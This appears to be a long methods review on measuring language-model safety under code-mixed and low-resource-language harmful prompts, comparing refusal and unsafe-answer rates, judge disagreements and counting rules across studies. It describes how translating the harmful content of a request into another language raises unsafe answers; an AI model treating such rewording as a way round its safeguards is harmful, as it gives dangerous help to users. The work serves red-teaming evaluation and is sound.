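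Bilinguals do not choose which words to switch by comparing a sentence with a harmless version of it. Raters in the study by Winata and colleagues preferred mixes that follow the grammar of the language other than English, and *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes realistic use as a native-language sentence with English technical terms. The *Minionese* mixes instead put the most telling words of an English sentence into another language.

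The frame affects how well models understand a mix. Park and colleagues gave ten models English trivia questions and mixed versions of the same questions in nine language pairs. The average F1 score was 14.8 in English, 11.3 for mixes with English grammar and 8.7 for mixes with the other language's grammar. All ten models scored lower with the other language's grammar than with English grammar. This evidence is firmer than that from the earlier CodeMixQA tests, in which two models accounted for most of the difference. It suggests that safety prompts with an English frame are easier for models to understand than the prompts bilingual users would write.

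A realistic mix might therefore produce more misunderstandings. It might also leave a harmful technical term in English, where a model's safety training is most likely to catch it. Both effects would reduce harmful answers, and *Minionese* would then overstate the risk. But a native speaker could phrase a request more skilfully than a word-by-word translation, which would increase the risk.

Llama failed to refuse 82 percent of the Yoruba mixes, 85 percent of the Zulu mixes and 46 percent of the Guaraní mixes. Ifebi and colleagues think mixing disrupts how a model identifies the input language, but they leave a direct test to future work. A simpler explanation for the low-resource languages is that the model can't interpret the translated words. Those words are the only difference between a harmful prompt and its harmless twin, so without them the model can barely distinguish the two and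 has no basis for refusing either. The team also generated answers to the harmless prompts, so it could check how often a model responds to both twins in the same way.

### One set of requests in five forms

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025 and scored refusals and unsafe answers separately. They sent each request in five forms: the original English, English that had been translated into another language and back, Chinese, a Chinese-English mix, and an indirect question. To make the mix, a program translated noun phrases into Chinese and left the rest of the sentence, including the verbs, in English. For example, "Write a recipe that can feed six people" might become "Write 食谱 that can feed 六个人". A judge model rated 94.1 percent of the mixes as keeping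 the original intent.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, mixed | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, round trip | Unsafe, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 89.2% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 91.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 76.8% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 63.2% | 14.9% | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 13.8% | 19.2% |
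| Average | 81.7% | 79.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 10.5% |

Mixing hardly raised the rate of unsafe answers for any model, and it more than halved the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though that model refused the mixed prompts less often. If Zhou and colleagues had counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, as *Minionese* does, they would have reported a safety gap of plus 8.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas counting unsafe answers gives minus 8.4. Averaged over the five models, the gap is plus 2.3 points when counting non-refusals and minus 1.9 when counting unsafe answers.

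The fall in unsafe answers may be partly an artifact of the limit on answer length. Zhou and colleagues cut off every answer at 256 tokens, and note that a long answer may not have reached its harmful part by then. In later work by an overlapping team, 10 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers ran past a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the rate varied with how the prompt was mixed. If the mixed prompts led Gemini 2.5 Pro to write longer introductions, the 256-token limit would have hidden more of its unsafe content.

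The round-trip column is relevant to the Korean and Hindi jumps. Zhou and colleagues accepted a round-trip version only if its wording had changed noticeably, and refusals still fell by less than a point on average, so a round trip doesn't in general make models less likely to refuse a request. But these prompts ended up in English, which the models handle best, and a small change in Korean or Hindi wording could matter more.

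Responses to individual requests changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. For 5.4 to 13.0 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the answer was safe in the original English and unsafe in at least one other form. To check that this wasn't chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the English prompts to two of the models five times, and none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. Models also answered between 6 and 18 percent of the harmless prompts in the original form but refused them in another. Rewording seems to make models less consistent, not just less safe, so a single synthetic version of a request doesn't reliably predict how a model would treat a natural one, even if the two versions have the same average failure rate.

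### Translating the request or its content

The program that built these mixed prompts used grammar to choose which noun phrases to translate, so the number of translated phrases varied from prompt to prompt. This design also couldn't test whether it mattered which phrases were translated. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, a follow-up by a team with some of the same members, controls both the number and the choice of translated pieces.

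The team divided each harmful prompt into a request phrase, which tells the model what to produce, and an operation phrase, which holds the harmful content. Any remaining words form a frame that stays in English. Either phrase can be in English, Spanish or Chinese, which gives nine versions. A harmless sentence has these four versions with Spanish:

| Request phrase | Operation phrase | Prompt | Translation dose |
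|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Write a recipe that can feed six people. | 0 |
| Spanish | English | Escribe una receta that can feed six people. | 1 |
| English | Spanish | Write a recipe that can alimentar a seis personas. | 1 |
| Spanish | Spanish | Escribe una receta that can alimentar a seis personas. | 2 |

The two middle versions contain the same languages and the same number of translated spans. The team subtracts the third version's refusal rate from the second's and calls the result a swap effect. A positive effect means that the model refuses more often when the request phrase is translated than when the harmful content is.

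The results cover 190 harmful requests. The last three columns show the unsafe answers for English and for the two single-span Spanish mixes.

| Model | Spanish swap effect | Chinese swap effect | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, request in Spanish | Unsafe, content in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 points | +5.3 points | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 points | −0.5 points | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
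| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 points | +1.6 points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 points | +2.6 points | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% |

For Mistral, a benchmark that translated the request phrase into Spanish would measure a safety gap of half a point, while one that translated the harmful content would measure a gap of 11.5 points. Both sets of prompts would fit the description "English-Spanish code-mixing with one translated span". The code-mixed prompts in *Minionese* resemble the second kind, so its choice of which words to translate probably produces higher failure rates than translating the request phrase would.

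The evidence for most of these effects is modest. The planned analysis covered two models, Gemini and DeepSeek. For Gemini in Spanish, 12 prompts drew a refusal only when the request phrase was translated, and 2 only when the content was. That difference of 10 prompts, out of 188 with usable answers, gives the 5.3 points. Its p-value is 0.013, which would normally count as significant. But the team had planned six tests, and running several makes a chance result more likely, so it applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on. This raised the p-values of all three 5-point effects to 0.065, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

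The Mistral result in Spanish is stronger, with 28 prompts on one side and 2 on the other. The team added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results, but the Mistral result remained significant after correction for twelve tests. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97 percent of the prompts in every version, which left little room for an effect.

The swap changes both the meaning and the length of the translated phrase. Across the 190 requests, the Chinese operation phrases averaged 14.3 characters and the request phrases 6.1, so a prompt with translated content contains much more non-English text. The result could come from hiding the harmful words, from the amount of Chinese or Spanish, or from the model misunderstanding the prompt. When the team kept only prompts that Gemini could restate correctly, both of the model's swap effects remained positive.

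### Different numbers of translated spans

The team matched the translation dose because of a problem in its pilot, which used only English and Chinese. Some prompts end in a qualifier, such as "without using an oven" in a recipe request, and the pilot wrote the qualifier in the same language as the operation phrase. Translating the content of such a prompt therefore changed two spans, while translating the request changed one.

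Where the doses differed in this way, Gemini gave unsafe answers 13.2 points more often with the content translated than with the request translated. Where they matched, the gap was 0.0. These results don't establish that the extra span caused the whole gap, because they come from different requests, 53 in one group and 38 in the other. Requests with a qualifier may differ from those without one in other ways, such as length or subject.

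The contrast also depends on which answers are counted. The team counted a prompt as unsafe if either of two answers was unsafe. With only the first answer, the gaps were 5.7 points where the doses differed and 7.9 where they matched, so the pattern reversed. With only the second, they were 11.3 and 0.0. Refusals didn't follow the pattern, since they fell more where the doses matched (13.2 points) than where they differed (7.5). The pilot is a good reason to match the dose, but it does not show how much a second translated span adds.

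In the main study, translating both phrases into Spanish gave unsafe rates of 10.1 percent for Gemini and 21.6 percent for Mistral, about the same as translating the content alone. For these models and this language, what a translated span contains seems to matter more than whether the prompt has one or two.

### Prompts that drop out

A judge model scored the prompts' naturalness from 1 to 5, and no bilingual speakers rated the mixes. The team removed only prompts that scored 1, meaning that they could not be read as a sentence. Requiring at least a 3 might have removed more artifacts, but it would have kept only 44 percent of the prompts in one of the mixed versions, compared with 95 percent of the monolingual prompts.

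A filter that removes so many more prompts from one side changes which requests the test covers. Suppose that a model fails on 2 percent of 50 plainly worded requests and 20 percent of 50 complicated ones, and that mixing does not change either rate. Complicated requests are harder to mix well, so the filter might keep 48 plain and 47 complicated prompts in English, but 40 plain and 4 complicated ones in the mix. The failure rate would then be 10.9 percent in English and 3.6 percent in the mix. Mixing would appear to make the model safer by 7.3 percentage points, but the entire difference would come from the filter removing more of the complicated requests from the mix.

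Keeping only requests that pass in both versions removes this false gap and makes the comparison fair, but it leaves 44 requests, nearly all of them plainly worded. If slang, insults or specialised terms make a request both hard to mix by machine and more likely to get a harmful answer, the filtered test will miss the cases that matter most to bilingual users.

The team's filters, though lenient, changed the mix of topics in the set. Three language models marked the two phrases in each of the 300 original harmful requests, and at least two models agreed on the phrases in 245. A judge model then checked that each version kept the original intent, and the team analysed only the 190 requests that passed every check in all nine versions. These included 39 of the 48 requests about cybercrime, 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm, and none of the 45 about copyright.

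Most of those losses had little to do with bad mixing. The judge marked 24 of the copyright prompts as having lost their intent in the English version, even though that version was identical to the original. It often returned no verdict on chemical and biological prompts, perhaps because it refused to respond to them.

The requests lost to the filter may explain a large difference in refusal rates between the two studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 80.0 percent of the original English requests in the August study and 95.8 percent in the follow-up, which drew on the same 370. Copyright requests made up 53 of the 370, or 14 percent. If Gemini refused none of those, losing them would account for most of the 16-point difference. The judge and the answer length also changed, and the provider may have updated the model, so it is unknown exactly how much of the difference the filter caused.

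## Telling misunderstanding from unsafe compliance

A model's response to a mixed prompt is sometimes neither a refusal nor harmful help. In the Cohere Labs project, a volunteer team tested a multilingual model on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. Many responses were in the wrong language, translated the prompt instead of answering it, or made no sense. The team labeled these separately as "confused".

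The model, Tiny Aya Global, refused about 66 percent of the prompts and gave confused responses to about 30 percent, which leaves about 4 percent harmful answers. The team notes that a benchmark with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would rate the model 96 percent safe. These figures are preliminary, and the team's post does not give the number of prompts.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on how confused responses are counted. Out of 100 prompts, 4 drew harmful answers and 30 drew confused responses. Counting only the harmful answers as failures gives a rate of 4 percent. Counting every non-refusal, as Ifebi and colleagues did in *Minionese*, gives 34 percent. Excluding the confused responses from the total gives 4 out of 70, or 5.7 percent.

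The 5.7 percent figure is based on the assumption that the model would have treated the 30 confusing prompts like the other 70 if it had understood them. Let q be the fraction of those 30 that would then have drawn harmful answers. A model that understood everything would have a failure rate of 4 + 30q percent. If q is 0.057, the rate is 5.7 percent, and if q is 0.2, it is 10 percent. The rate could range from 4 percent, if the model would have refused all 30, to 34 percent, if it would have complied with all of them. The team expects confused responses to turn into refusals or compliance as models improve, but cannot predict which.

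The figure also assumes that the model understood every prompt it refused. If 20 of the 66 refusals were reactions to text it couldn't follow, it understood only 50 prompts, and the figure becomes 4 out of 50, or 8 percent.

The choice of rule matters even more in a comparison with natural prompts. The table sets the Tiny Aya count beside invented figures in which natural prompts confuse the model less often.

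| Prompts | Refused | Confused | Harmful | Rate, harmful only | Rate, all non-refusals | Rate, confused left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 66 | 30 | 4 | 4% | 34% | 5.7% |
| Natural (invented) | 85 | 10 | 5 | 5% | 15% | 5.6% |
| Distortion | | | | −1 point | +19 points | about 0 |

Given the same 200 responses, one researcher would conclude that synthetic prompts slightly understate the risk to bilingual people, while another would conclude that they greatly overstate it.

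### A gap that changes sign

Published results contain a reversal of this kind. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, machine-translated harmful English prompts into other languages and had GPT-4 sort the responses into three groups. A response was irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the instruction, harmful if it addressed the request and had harmful content, and harmless if it recognised the malicious intent and refused. From these labels they calculated two rates:

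- harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)
- following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all responses

Their harmful rate leaves out irrelevant responses, so it corresponds to the 5.7 percent in the Tiny Aya count. Multiplying the harmful rate by the following rate gives the harmful share of all responses.

The table does this for Llama-2-chat (7B), an open model from 2023. The high-resource languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource languages are Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. The last two rows are approximate because they are products of group averages.

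| Measure | High-resource | Low-resource | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following rate | 90.8% | 36.8% | −54.0 points |
| Harmful, irrelevant responses left out | 35.6% | 57.0% | +21.4 points |
| Harmful, share of all responses | 32% | 21% | −11 points |
| All non-refusals | 42% | 84% | +43 points |

A benchmark that counted harmful answers among all responses would rate this model safer in Hausa and Igbo than in English and French. The model failed to follow nearly two thirds of the low-resource prompts, so it had few chances to give a harmful answer. By Shen and colleagues' harmful rate, it is much less safe in Hausa and Igbo.

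For GPT-4, which follows instructions better, the rule changes the size of the gap but not its direction. Across nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate averages 30 percent and the following rate 74 percent in the results table, although the paper's introduction gives 35 and 80 percent. By the table's figures, 22 percent of all responses are harmful and 48 percent are non-refusals, while in nine high-resource languages every rule gives about 1 percent. The rule also changes how the languages rank. Kamba has a higher harmful rate than Armenian (28 percent against 26), but harmful answers make up a larger share of all responses in Armenian (21 percent against 18).

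Shen and colleagues trace the irrelevant responses to the small amount of text in low-resource languages in the models' training data. Some may instead come from artifacts in the prompts, since a machine translation that has lost the original meaning would also lead to an irrelevant response.

Studies also need a rule for scoring empty replies. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* treated them as missing data. Scoring ten empty replies as non-refusals would have inflated its main contrasts by 1.0 and 1.5 points, a noticeable amount when most of its effects were about 5 points.

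### Comprehension scores for refusals

Yoo and colleagues tried to measure understanding directly by asking GPT-4o whether each response was relevant to the prompt. Besides the harmful prompts, they tested 300 harmless general-knowledge questions, code-mixed in the same way. The table compares the comprehension scores.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, mixed | Fall | Harmless, English | Harmless, mixed | Fall |
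|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.2% | 65.4% | 28.8 | 96.4% | 78.9% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 67.2% | 21.8 | 98.9% | 83.2% | 15.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 80.3% | 15.2 | 99.0% | 81.4% | 17.6 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 97.2% | 78.1% | 19.1 | 98.2% | 79.0% | 19.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 90.2% | 85.1% | 5.0 | 95.9% | 87.6% | 8.2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 91.1% | 70.2% | 20.9 | 94.6% | 77.6% | 17.0 |
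| Average | 92.8% | 74.4% | 18.5 | 97.2% | 81.3% | 15.9 |

The scores on harmless questions are good evidence that these mixes are hard to understand, because models have no reason to refuse a question about sociology. Roughly one response in five missed the point of the question.

Yoo and colleagues also conclude that unsafe content itself hinders understanding. The table supports this only weakly, since the fall was larger on harmful prompts for just three of the six models. The two sets of prompts also use different languages. The harmful prompts include Javanese, Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese, while the harmless ones include German, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi instead.

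The judge is instructed to give a plain refusal of a harmful prompt full marks for comprehension, even though "I can't help with that" fits any prompt. A model might write that sentence because it understood the whole request, because it noticed a single alarming word in a jumble, or because it declines whatever it can't read. When a model refuses, the score therefore can't separate a safety decision from a misunderstanding, a distinction that safety testing requires.

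The judge was also inconsistent. GPT-4o refused nearly all the plain English requests, yet the judge gave it only 89 percent for comprehension on them, compared with 99 percent on harmless English questions. The inconsistency may come partly from the judge's instructions, under which a response gets no marks for asking the user to clarify the prompt but full marks for requesting further details.

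Even on harmless questions, a model can give a relevant response without understanding what was asked. Yoo and colleagues also scored the same responses for correctness, and the average fell from 74.8 percent for English questions to 56.5 percent for code-mixed questions. If all the correct answers were also relevant, 77 percent of the relevant English answers were correct, compared with 69 percent of the relevant code-mixed ones. Some models may have recognised the topic of a code-mixed question without understanding the question itself, but they may also find it harder to recall facts when the prompt is code-mixed.

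Refusal labels can also mislead because a model may refuse more often and still be vulnerable to attack. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes tests in 12 Indic languages in which prompts that required a structured data format led to more refusals, but attacks still succeeded.

### Mixed prompts with nothing to refuse

Harmless tasks with known answers avoid the problem of refusals. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to code-mix multiple-choice tests of reading, general knowledge and logical inference, then gave them to eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

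Inserting Arabic, German, French or Chinese nouns into English text lowered average accuracy from 60.5 to 54.9 percent. Large models lost less accuracy. Llama 70B fell from 70 percent to 66 or 67 percent, depending on the language. Llama 8B fell from 59 percent to between 48 and 52 percent.

The noun swaps followed grammatical theories of code-mixing. Mohamed and colleagues expected random switching to do more damage, so they also replaced about a fifth of the words without regard to grammar. Average accuracy with the random swaps was 55.5 percent, slightly higher than with the grammatical ones. On CodeMixQA, average scores for random and grammatical mixes also differed by only half a point. If unnatural switch points were a major cause of misunderstanding, models should have scored clearly lower on the random mixes. However, the two methods may not have replaced the same number of words,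 and a model can often choose the right option without following every word of a question.

When Claude instead replaced nouns in Arabic text with English ones, the models' average accuracy rose from 46.5 to 52.6 percent. German, French and Chinese gained 2 to 3 points. Mixed Arabic-English text was therefore easier for the models than Arabic but harder than English. A safety gap measured against English would include the extra confusion from mixing. Compared with unmixed Arabic, mixing would reduce confusion, so the models could give more harmful answers simply because they understood more of the requests.

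Confused responses also complicate accuracy tests. In *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) gave models two sentences in different languages and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They marked answers they couldn't match to one of these three labels as wrong, and also reported them separately. Gemma-7B scored 17 percent on all-English pairs. Guessing would give 33 percent, so simple incomprehension can't explain the low score. Bad formatting or a systematic confusion of the labels is more likely. When the second sentence was in Hindi, the score rose to 32.9 percent, which is still only about chance. Abdaljalil and colleagues warn against reading such gains from language mixing as better reasoning.

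### Asking the model to restate the prompt

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* tested comprehension of harmful prompts without relying on the original responses. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each prompt in a separate conversation and asked the model to state the request and the harmful content rather than act on them. A judge model then checked both parts. For "Escribe una receta that can feed six people", a correct restatement would identify writing a recipe and feeding six people.

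Gemini recovered both parts of 1,895 of the 2,693 prompts, or 70.4 percent. The total includes unmixed English prompts and harmless ones, so this isn't a comprehension rate for harmful mixed prompts. It may also understate comprehension, because a model can understand a sentence but divide it differently from the answer key, or may decline to restate a harmful request.

The team then recalculated Gemini's swap effects using only the requests for which Gemini had recovered both parts of both prompts. A swap effect is the refusal rate with the request phrase translated minus the refusal rate with the harmful content translated.

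| Language | Swap effect, all requests | Requests | Swap effect, recovered pairs | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +5.3 points | 188 | +4.6 points | 130 |
| Chinese | +5.3 points | 187 | +6.0 points | 133 |

Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in refusals, though the evidence is thin. In the restricted Spanish comparison, 7 requests drew a refusal only when the request phrase was translated, and 1 only when the content was translated. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 7 percent of the time. The Chinese split was 9 to 1.

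In the team's pilot, the same restriction reduced the effect that translating the harmful content had on unsafe answers from 7.2 to 3.8 points. The effect must therefore have been larger among the excluded requests. That is odd if Gemini had misread them, since a model can hardly give useful help with a request it has misunderstood. The check may have excluded some requests that Gemini did understand.

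The check also puts the prompt inside new instructions, which may affect whether the model understands it. In a separate experiment, Mohamed and colleagues told models in advance that a question would mix English with another language. Qwen 72B's accuracy on English-Chinese questions rose from 65 to 72 percent, while Llama 70B's fell from 67 to 50. If one added instruction can change accuracy that much, a model may understand a prompt during the check but not during the safety test, or the reverse.

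### Which requests remain

Comparing only the prompts the model understood can bias the results in the same way as a naturalness filter, because code-mixing affects which prompts the model understands.

Suppose the 30 synthetic prompts that confused Tiny Aya were the ones with slang and indirect wording, and that bilingual people wrote natural versions of all 100 requests. Suppose also that the model understands every natural version, and that wording doesn't affect how it treats a request it has understood. It gives harmful answers to the same 4 of the 70 plain requests as before, and to 6 of the 30 slangy ones it had misread, so the natural failure rate is 10 percent. The synthetic rate among understood prompts is still 5.7 percent. This 4.3-point gap arises only because the synthetic rate leaves out the slangy requests, which the model handles worst, but it could be mistaken for evidence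 that synthetic prompts make the model more cautious.

As with the naturalness filter, keeping only the requests that pass in both versions removes the false gap but excludes the hard cases. Here, the hard cases are the 30 slangy requests, where rewording turned 6 harmful answers into confused ones.

The recovered pairs in the Gemini comparison are matched in this way, so the estimates of 4.6 and 6.0 points are fair for the requests they cover. They aren't directly comparable with the original 5.3, because nearly a third of the requests have dropped out. The Spanish effect could have shrunk because misunderstanding had inflated it or because the remaining requests are less sensitive to the swap. Comprehension is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the treatment under study (here, the translation) has already influenced it, so the team uses the restricted results only as a check on its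 main analysis.

Conditioning on comprehension is riskier still if the comprehension label comes from the model's own response, as in the scoring by Yoo and colleagues. Refusals count as understood, so unreadable prompts that the model refused stay in the sample, while those that drew nonsense are dropped. If two models understood equally little, the one that refuses unreadable text would then get the lower failure rate.

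### When the judge changes

All these calculations depend on the judge's labels being correct. In the pilot for the component study, the share of Gemini's responses labelled unsafe rose from 6.4 to 17.4 percent when a Qwen model from Alibaba replaced the main judge, a Claude model from Anthropic.

The difference between prompts depended much less on the judge. Translating the harmful content raised unsafe answers by 11.5 points under the Claude judge and by 9.9 under the Qwen judge. In the main study, no swap effect on unsafe answers changed by more than 1.1 points.

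The Qwen judge called 147 of the Claude judge's 152 unsafe responses unsafe too, along with 266 others. It apparently needed less practical detail to call a response unsafe and applied this lower threshold to both kinds of prompt, so most of the increase cancelled out in the difference between their unsafe rates. A third judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the Qwen judge on 42 of 53 responses where the Qwen and Claude judges disagreed. That proportion was about the same for replies in English and in Chinese script.

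Judge error does not always cancel out when a safety gap is calculated by subtracting one language's unsafe-response rate from another's. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both judged about 3 percent of the English responses unsafe. In Korean, GPT-4o judged 10.8 percent unsafe and Claude 15.6 percent, so the measured gap was about 8 points with GPT-4o and 13 with Claude.

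The study's judges also had an "invalid" label, which raises the problem of confused responses again. Their counts for Swahili give these rates:

| Judge | Unsafe | Unsafe or invalid | Unsafe, invalid left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 71.7% | 59.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.2% | 64.8% | 54.5% |

The judges' rates of unsafe responses differ by less than a point, but the gap grows to 7 points when invalid responses also count as failures. They disagree mostly about whether a response is safe or makes no sense. GPT-4o labeled 94 Swahili responses invalid and Claude labeled 71, while neither labeled any English responses invalid, so subtracting the English rate doesn't remove this disagreement.

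Part of the gap in *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of ten African languages, may also come from the evaluator. With a baseline evaluator, *AfriGuard* reports low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the languages and higher rates in English. With its own evaluator, it reports more refusals in the African languages. The paper suggests that this is partly because its evaluator could process long inputs that the baseline had cut off.

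### Checking the judge against people

After the component study's main experiment, two people labelled 185 of the models' responses without knowing the judges' labels, which model had answered, or how the prompt was built. They agreed on whether the model had refused in 183 of the 185 cases. They agreed on whether the answer was unsafe in 182 of the 183 cases where both were certain. The researchers settled the few open cases.

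The Claude judge matched the resulting human labels on refusal in 182 cases and on unsafe answers in 178. The Qwen judge matched them in 183 and 177. Nearly all the errors on unsafe answers were false alarms. People labeled 15 responses unsafe, while the judges labeled 20 and 21, so both judges overstated the unsafe rate by at least a third, though that proportion is very uncertain with only 15 cases.

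The audit can't show how well judges recognise confusion, because its two labels, refusal and unsafe, don't cover it. Confused responses were probably also rare in the sample. People labelled 164 responses as refusals and 15 as unsafe, which leaves only 6 with neither label if none had both. Agreement figures are also hard to interpret when a label is rare. For GPT-5.4-mini, the judges agreed 99.2 percent of the time on whether a response was unsafe, but one labelled 5 responses unsafe and the other labelled 19, with only 1 in common.

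Other human checks have similar limitations. In the study that compared GPT-4o and Claude Haiku as judges, people labelled a sample of 300 responses as safe or unsafe. They labelled 136 unsafe, while GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. These totals could be close even if people and GPT-4o disagreed about many individual responses. None of the 300 responses has the label "invalid", so the check doesn't test the category on which GPT-4o and Claude Haiku differed most in Swahili.

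In their red-teaming paper, Yoo and colleagues report a 92.5 percent correlation between GPT-4o's comprehension scores and one author's scores on 120 prompts. If that author followed the same rule as GPT-4o and gave refusals full marks, the correlation shows that GPT-4o applied the rule well, but not that the models understood the prompts they refused.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for 12 Indic languages, gives its judge four labels: safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Bilingual reviewers checked a 5 percent sample, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of about 0.64, which is reasonable but leaves room for errors larger than many of the gaps under study. *IndicSafe* also tried to rule out unreadable text as the cause of differences between languages by confirming that two multilingual tokenizers (programs that split text into pieces for a model) found no unknown pieces. However,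 a model may still not understand text that a tokenizer can split.

*RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models, has GPT-5.5 judge separately whether a response relates to the input, whether it is safe and whether it refuses. With separate labels, a researcher can apply any of the counting rules afterwards and check whether a conclusion depends on the rule chosen. But the relatedness label can't show whether a model understood a prompt it refused.

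### Translating responses before judging them

Some researchers translate responses into English so that the judge has to read only one language. Shen and colleagues used NLLB-1.3B both to translate the prompts from English and to translate the responses back. *Minionese*, by Ifebi and colleagues, also translates responses into English.

Translating responses into English before judging them can hide signs that the model misunderstood the prompt. The judge can no longer tell when a response was in the wrong language. A translation system trained to produce fluent sentences may also turn incoherent text into something that reads like an answer, or garble a clear answer until it looks irrelevant.

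A judge may label a response unsafe when the model has only translated a harmful prompt. Suppose a model receives "Shanivar neeras hai from that perspective" and, instead of replying, writes the whole sentence in Hindi. Translated back into English, the response is "Saturday is boring from that perspective", the original sentence. If that sentence had been a harmful request, the judge would see harmful wording that the model had only repeated.

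Translation errors can also change the label of a clear answer. A translator that drops a negation would turn a refusal into an offer of help, and one that loses a technical term could make a harmful answer look too vague to count as harmful. These errors are likely to be most common in the languages where the tested models are weakest, so they would distort the measured safety gap between languages as well as the overall level. Responses that mix languages add to the risk because many translation systems expect a single source language.

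*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) left responses untranslated because judging was more accurate that way in its preliminary experiments, so the judge had to assess responses in every language. Native speakers checked 100 responses per language, and agreement ranged from 0.86 in English to 0.70 in Bengali on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study uses the labels safe, unsafe and invalid but reports only the unsafe rate, so a reader can't tell whether a low rate in a language came from refusals or from responses that made no sense.

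## How to run a paired test of natural and synthetic prompts

To measure the distortion directly, researchers need to send natural and synthetic versions of the same request to the same model and score the responses by the same rules. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* comes closest among published designs. It tested nine versions of each harmful request, but all nine were machine-generated. A better design would add versions that bilingual people write or repair.

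### Four versions of one intent

The test should start from intents, which are short descriptions of a situation and what the person in it wants, with no suggested wording. If researchers instead gave bilinguals an English sentence to mix, they would get something close to a translation. *TyDi QA* (2020), a multilingual question-answering dataset, notes that translators tend to reuse the words of the English question.

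Researchers can collect many human-written prompts by describing scenarios to people. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI, collected 3,152 queries in five languages from 784 participants from 49 countries. Participants read or heard scenarios in which they might be talking to a machine, then typed or said what they would ask next to find out. Their queries were far more varied than machine-written ones. On a scale of how much two queries differ in meaning, pairs of human queries averaged 0.85 and pairs of machine-written queries averaged 0.53.

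Descriptions can still influence the wording. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) cites a set of booking dialogues in which the script told users they were looking for "a place to dine". One user then asked for "a place to dine at", where most people would probably say "Chinese restaurant". Pictures avoid this problem, but *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) reports that an earlier team that used drawings got sentences with diverse wording that did not mean exactly the same thing. A reasonable compromise is to write plain descriptions and show half the writers an English version and half a version in their other language. Researchers can then check whether the language of the description affects how writers mix the two languages.

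The instructions should say that the chatbot understands both languages. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) cites research in which multilingual users assumed that conversational agents spoke one language and adjusted their own language to match. The participant should also write first, because users pick up an agent's style of mixing. Bad mixing by the chatbot could spoil the session too. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), bilinguals who did a map task with a Spanish-English chatbot enjoyed it less and did worse when the bot mixed at random or wrote phrases such as "la fork".

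Each intent needs four versions. The invented examples in the table all come from one description, in which you can't attend Saturday's meeting and want help telling a colleague.

| Version | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| English | An English speaker, from the description | Write a message telling my colleague that I can't come to the meeting on Saturday. |
| Synthetic | The generator under study, from the English prompt | Write ek sandesh telling my sahkarmi that I can't come to the baithak on Saturday. |
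| Corrected | A bilingual, who repairs the synthetic prompt | Mere colleague ko ek message likho ki main Saturday ki meeting mein nahi aa sakta. |
| Natural | Another bilingual, from the description | Saturday ki meeting skip karni hai, Rohit ko kya bolun? |

The synthetic prompt uses formal Hindi words for "message", "colleague" and "meeting" inside an English sentence. The corrected prompt is the same request in wording a bilingual speaker would accept. The natural prompt means "I want to skip Saturday's meeting, what do I tell Rohit?" It includes the colleague's name and the word "skip", with no mention of a message.

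### What the corrected version adds

Researchers can use English, natural and synthetic prompts to calculate the two safety gaps and the distortion, which is the synthetic failure rate minus the natural one. But they can't tell from these prompts alone what causes the distortion. In the Saturday example, the synthetic and natural prompts differ in both wording and content, so either difference could contribute.

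The corrected prompt separates the two causes, because it has the content of the synthetic prompt without the faulty wording:

- synthetic − corrected = effect of faulty wording
- corrected − natural = effect of different content and style
- distortion = the sum of the two

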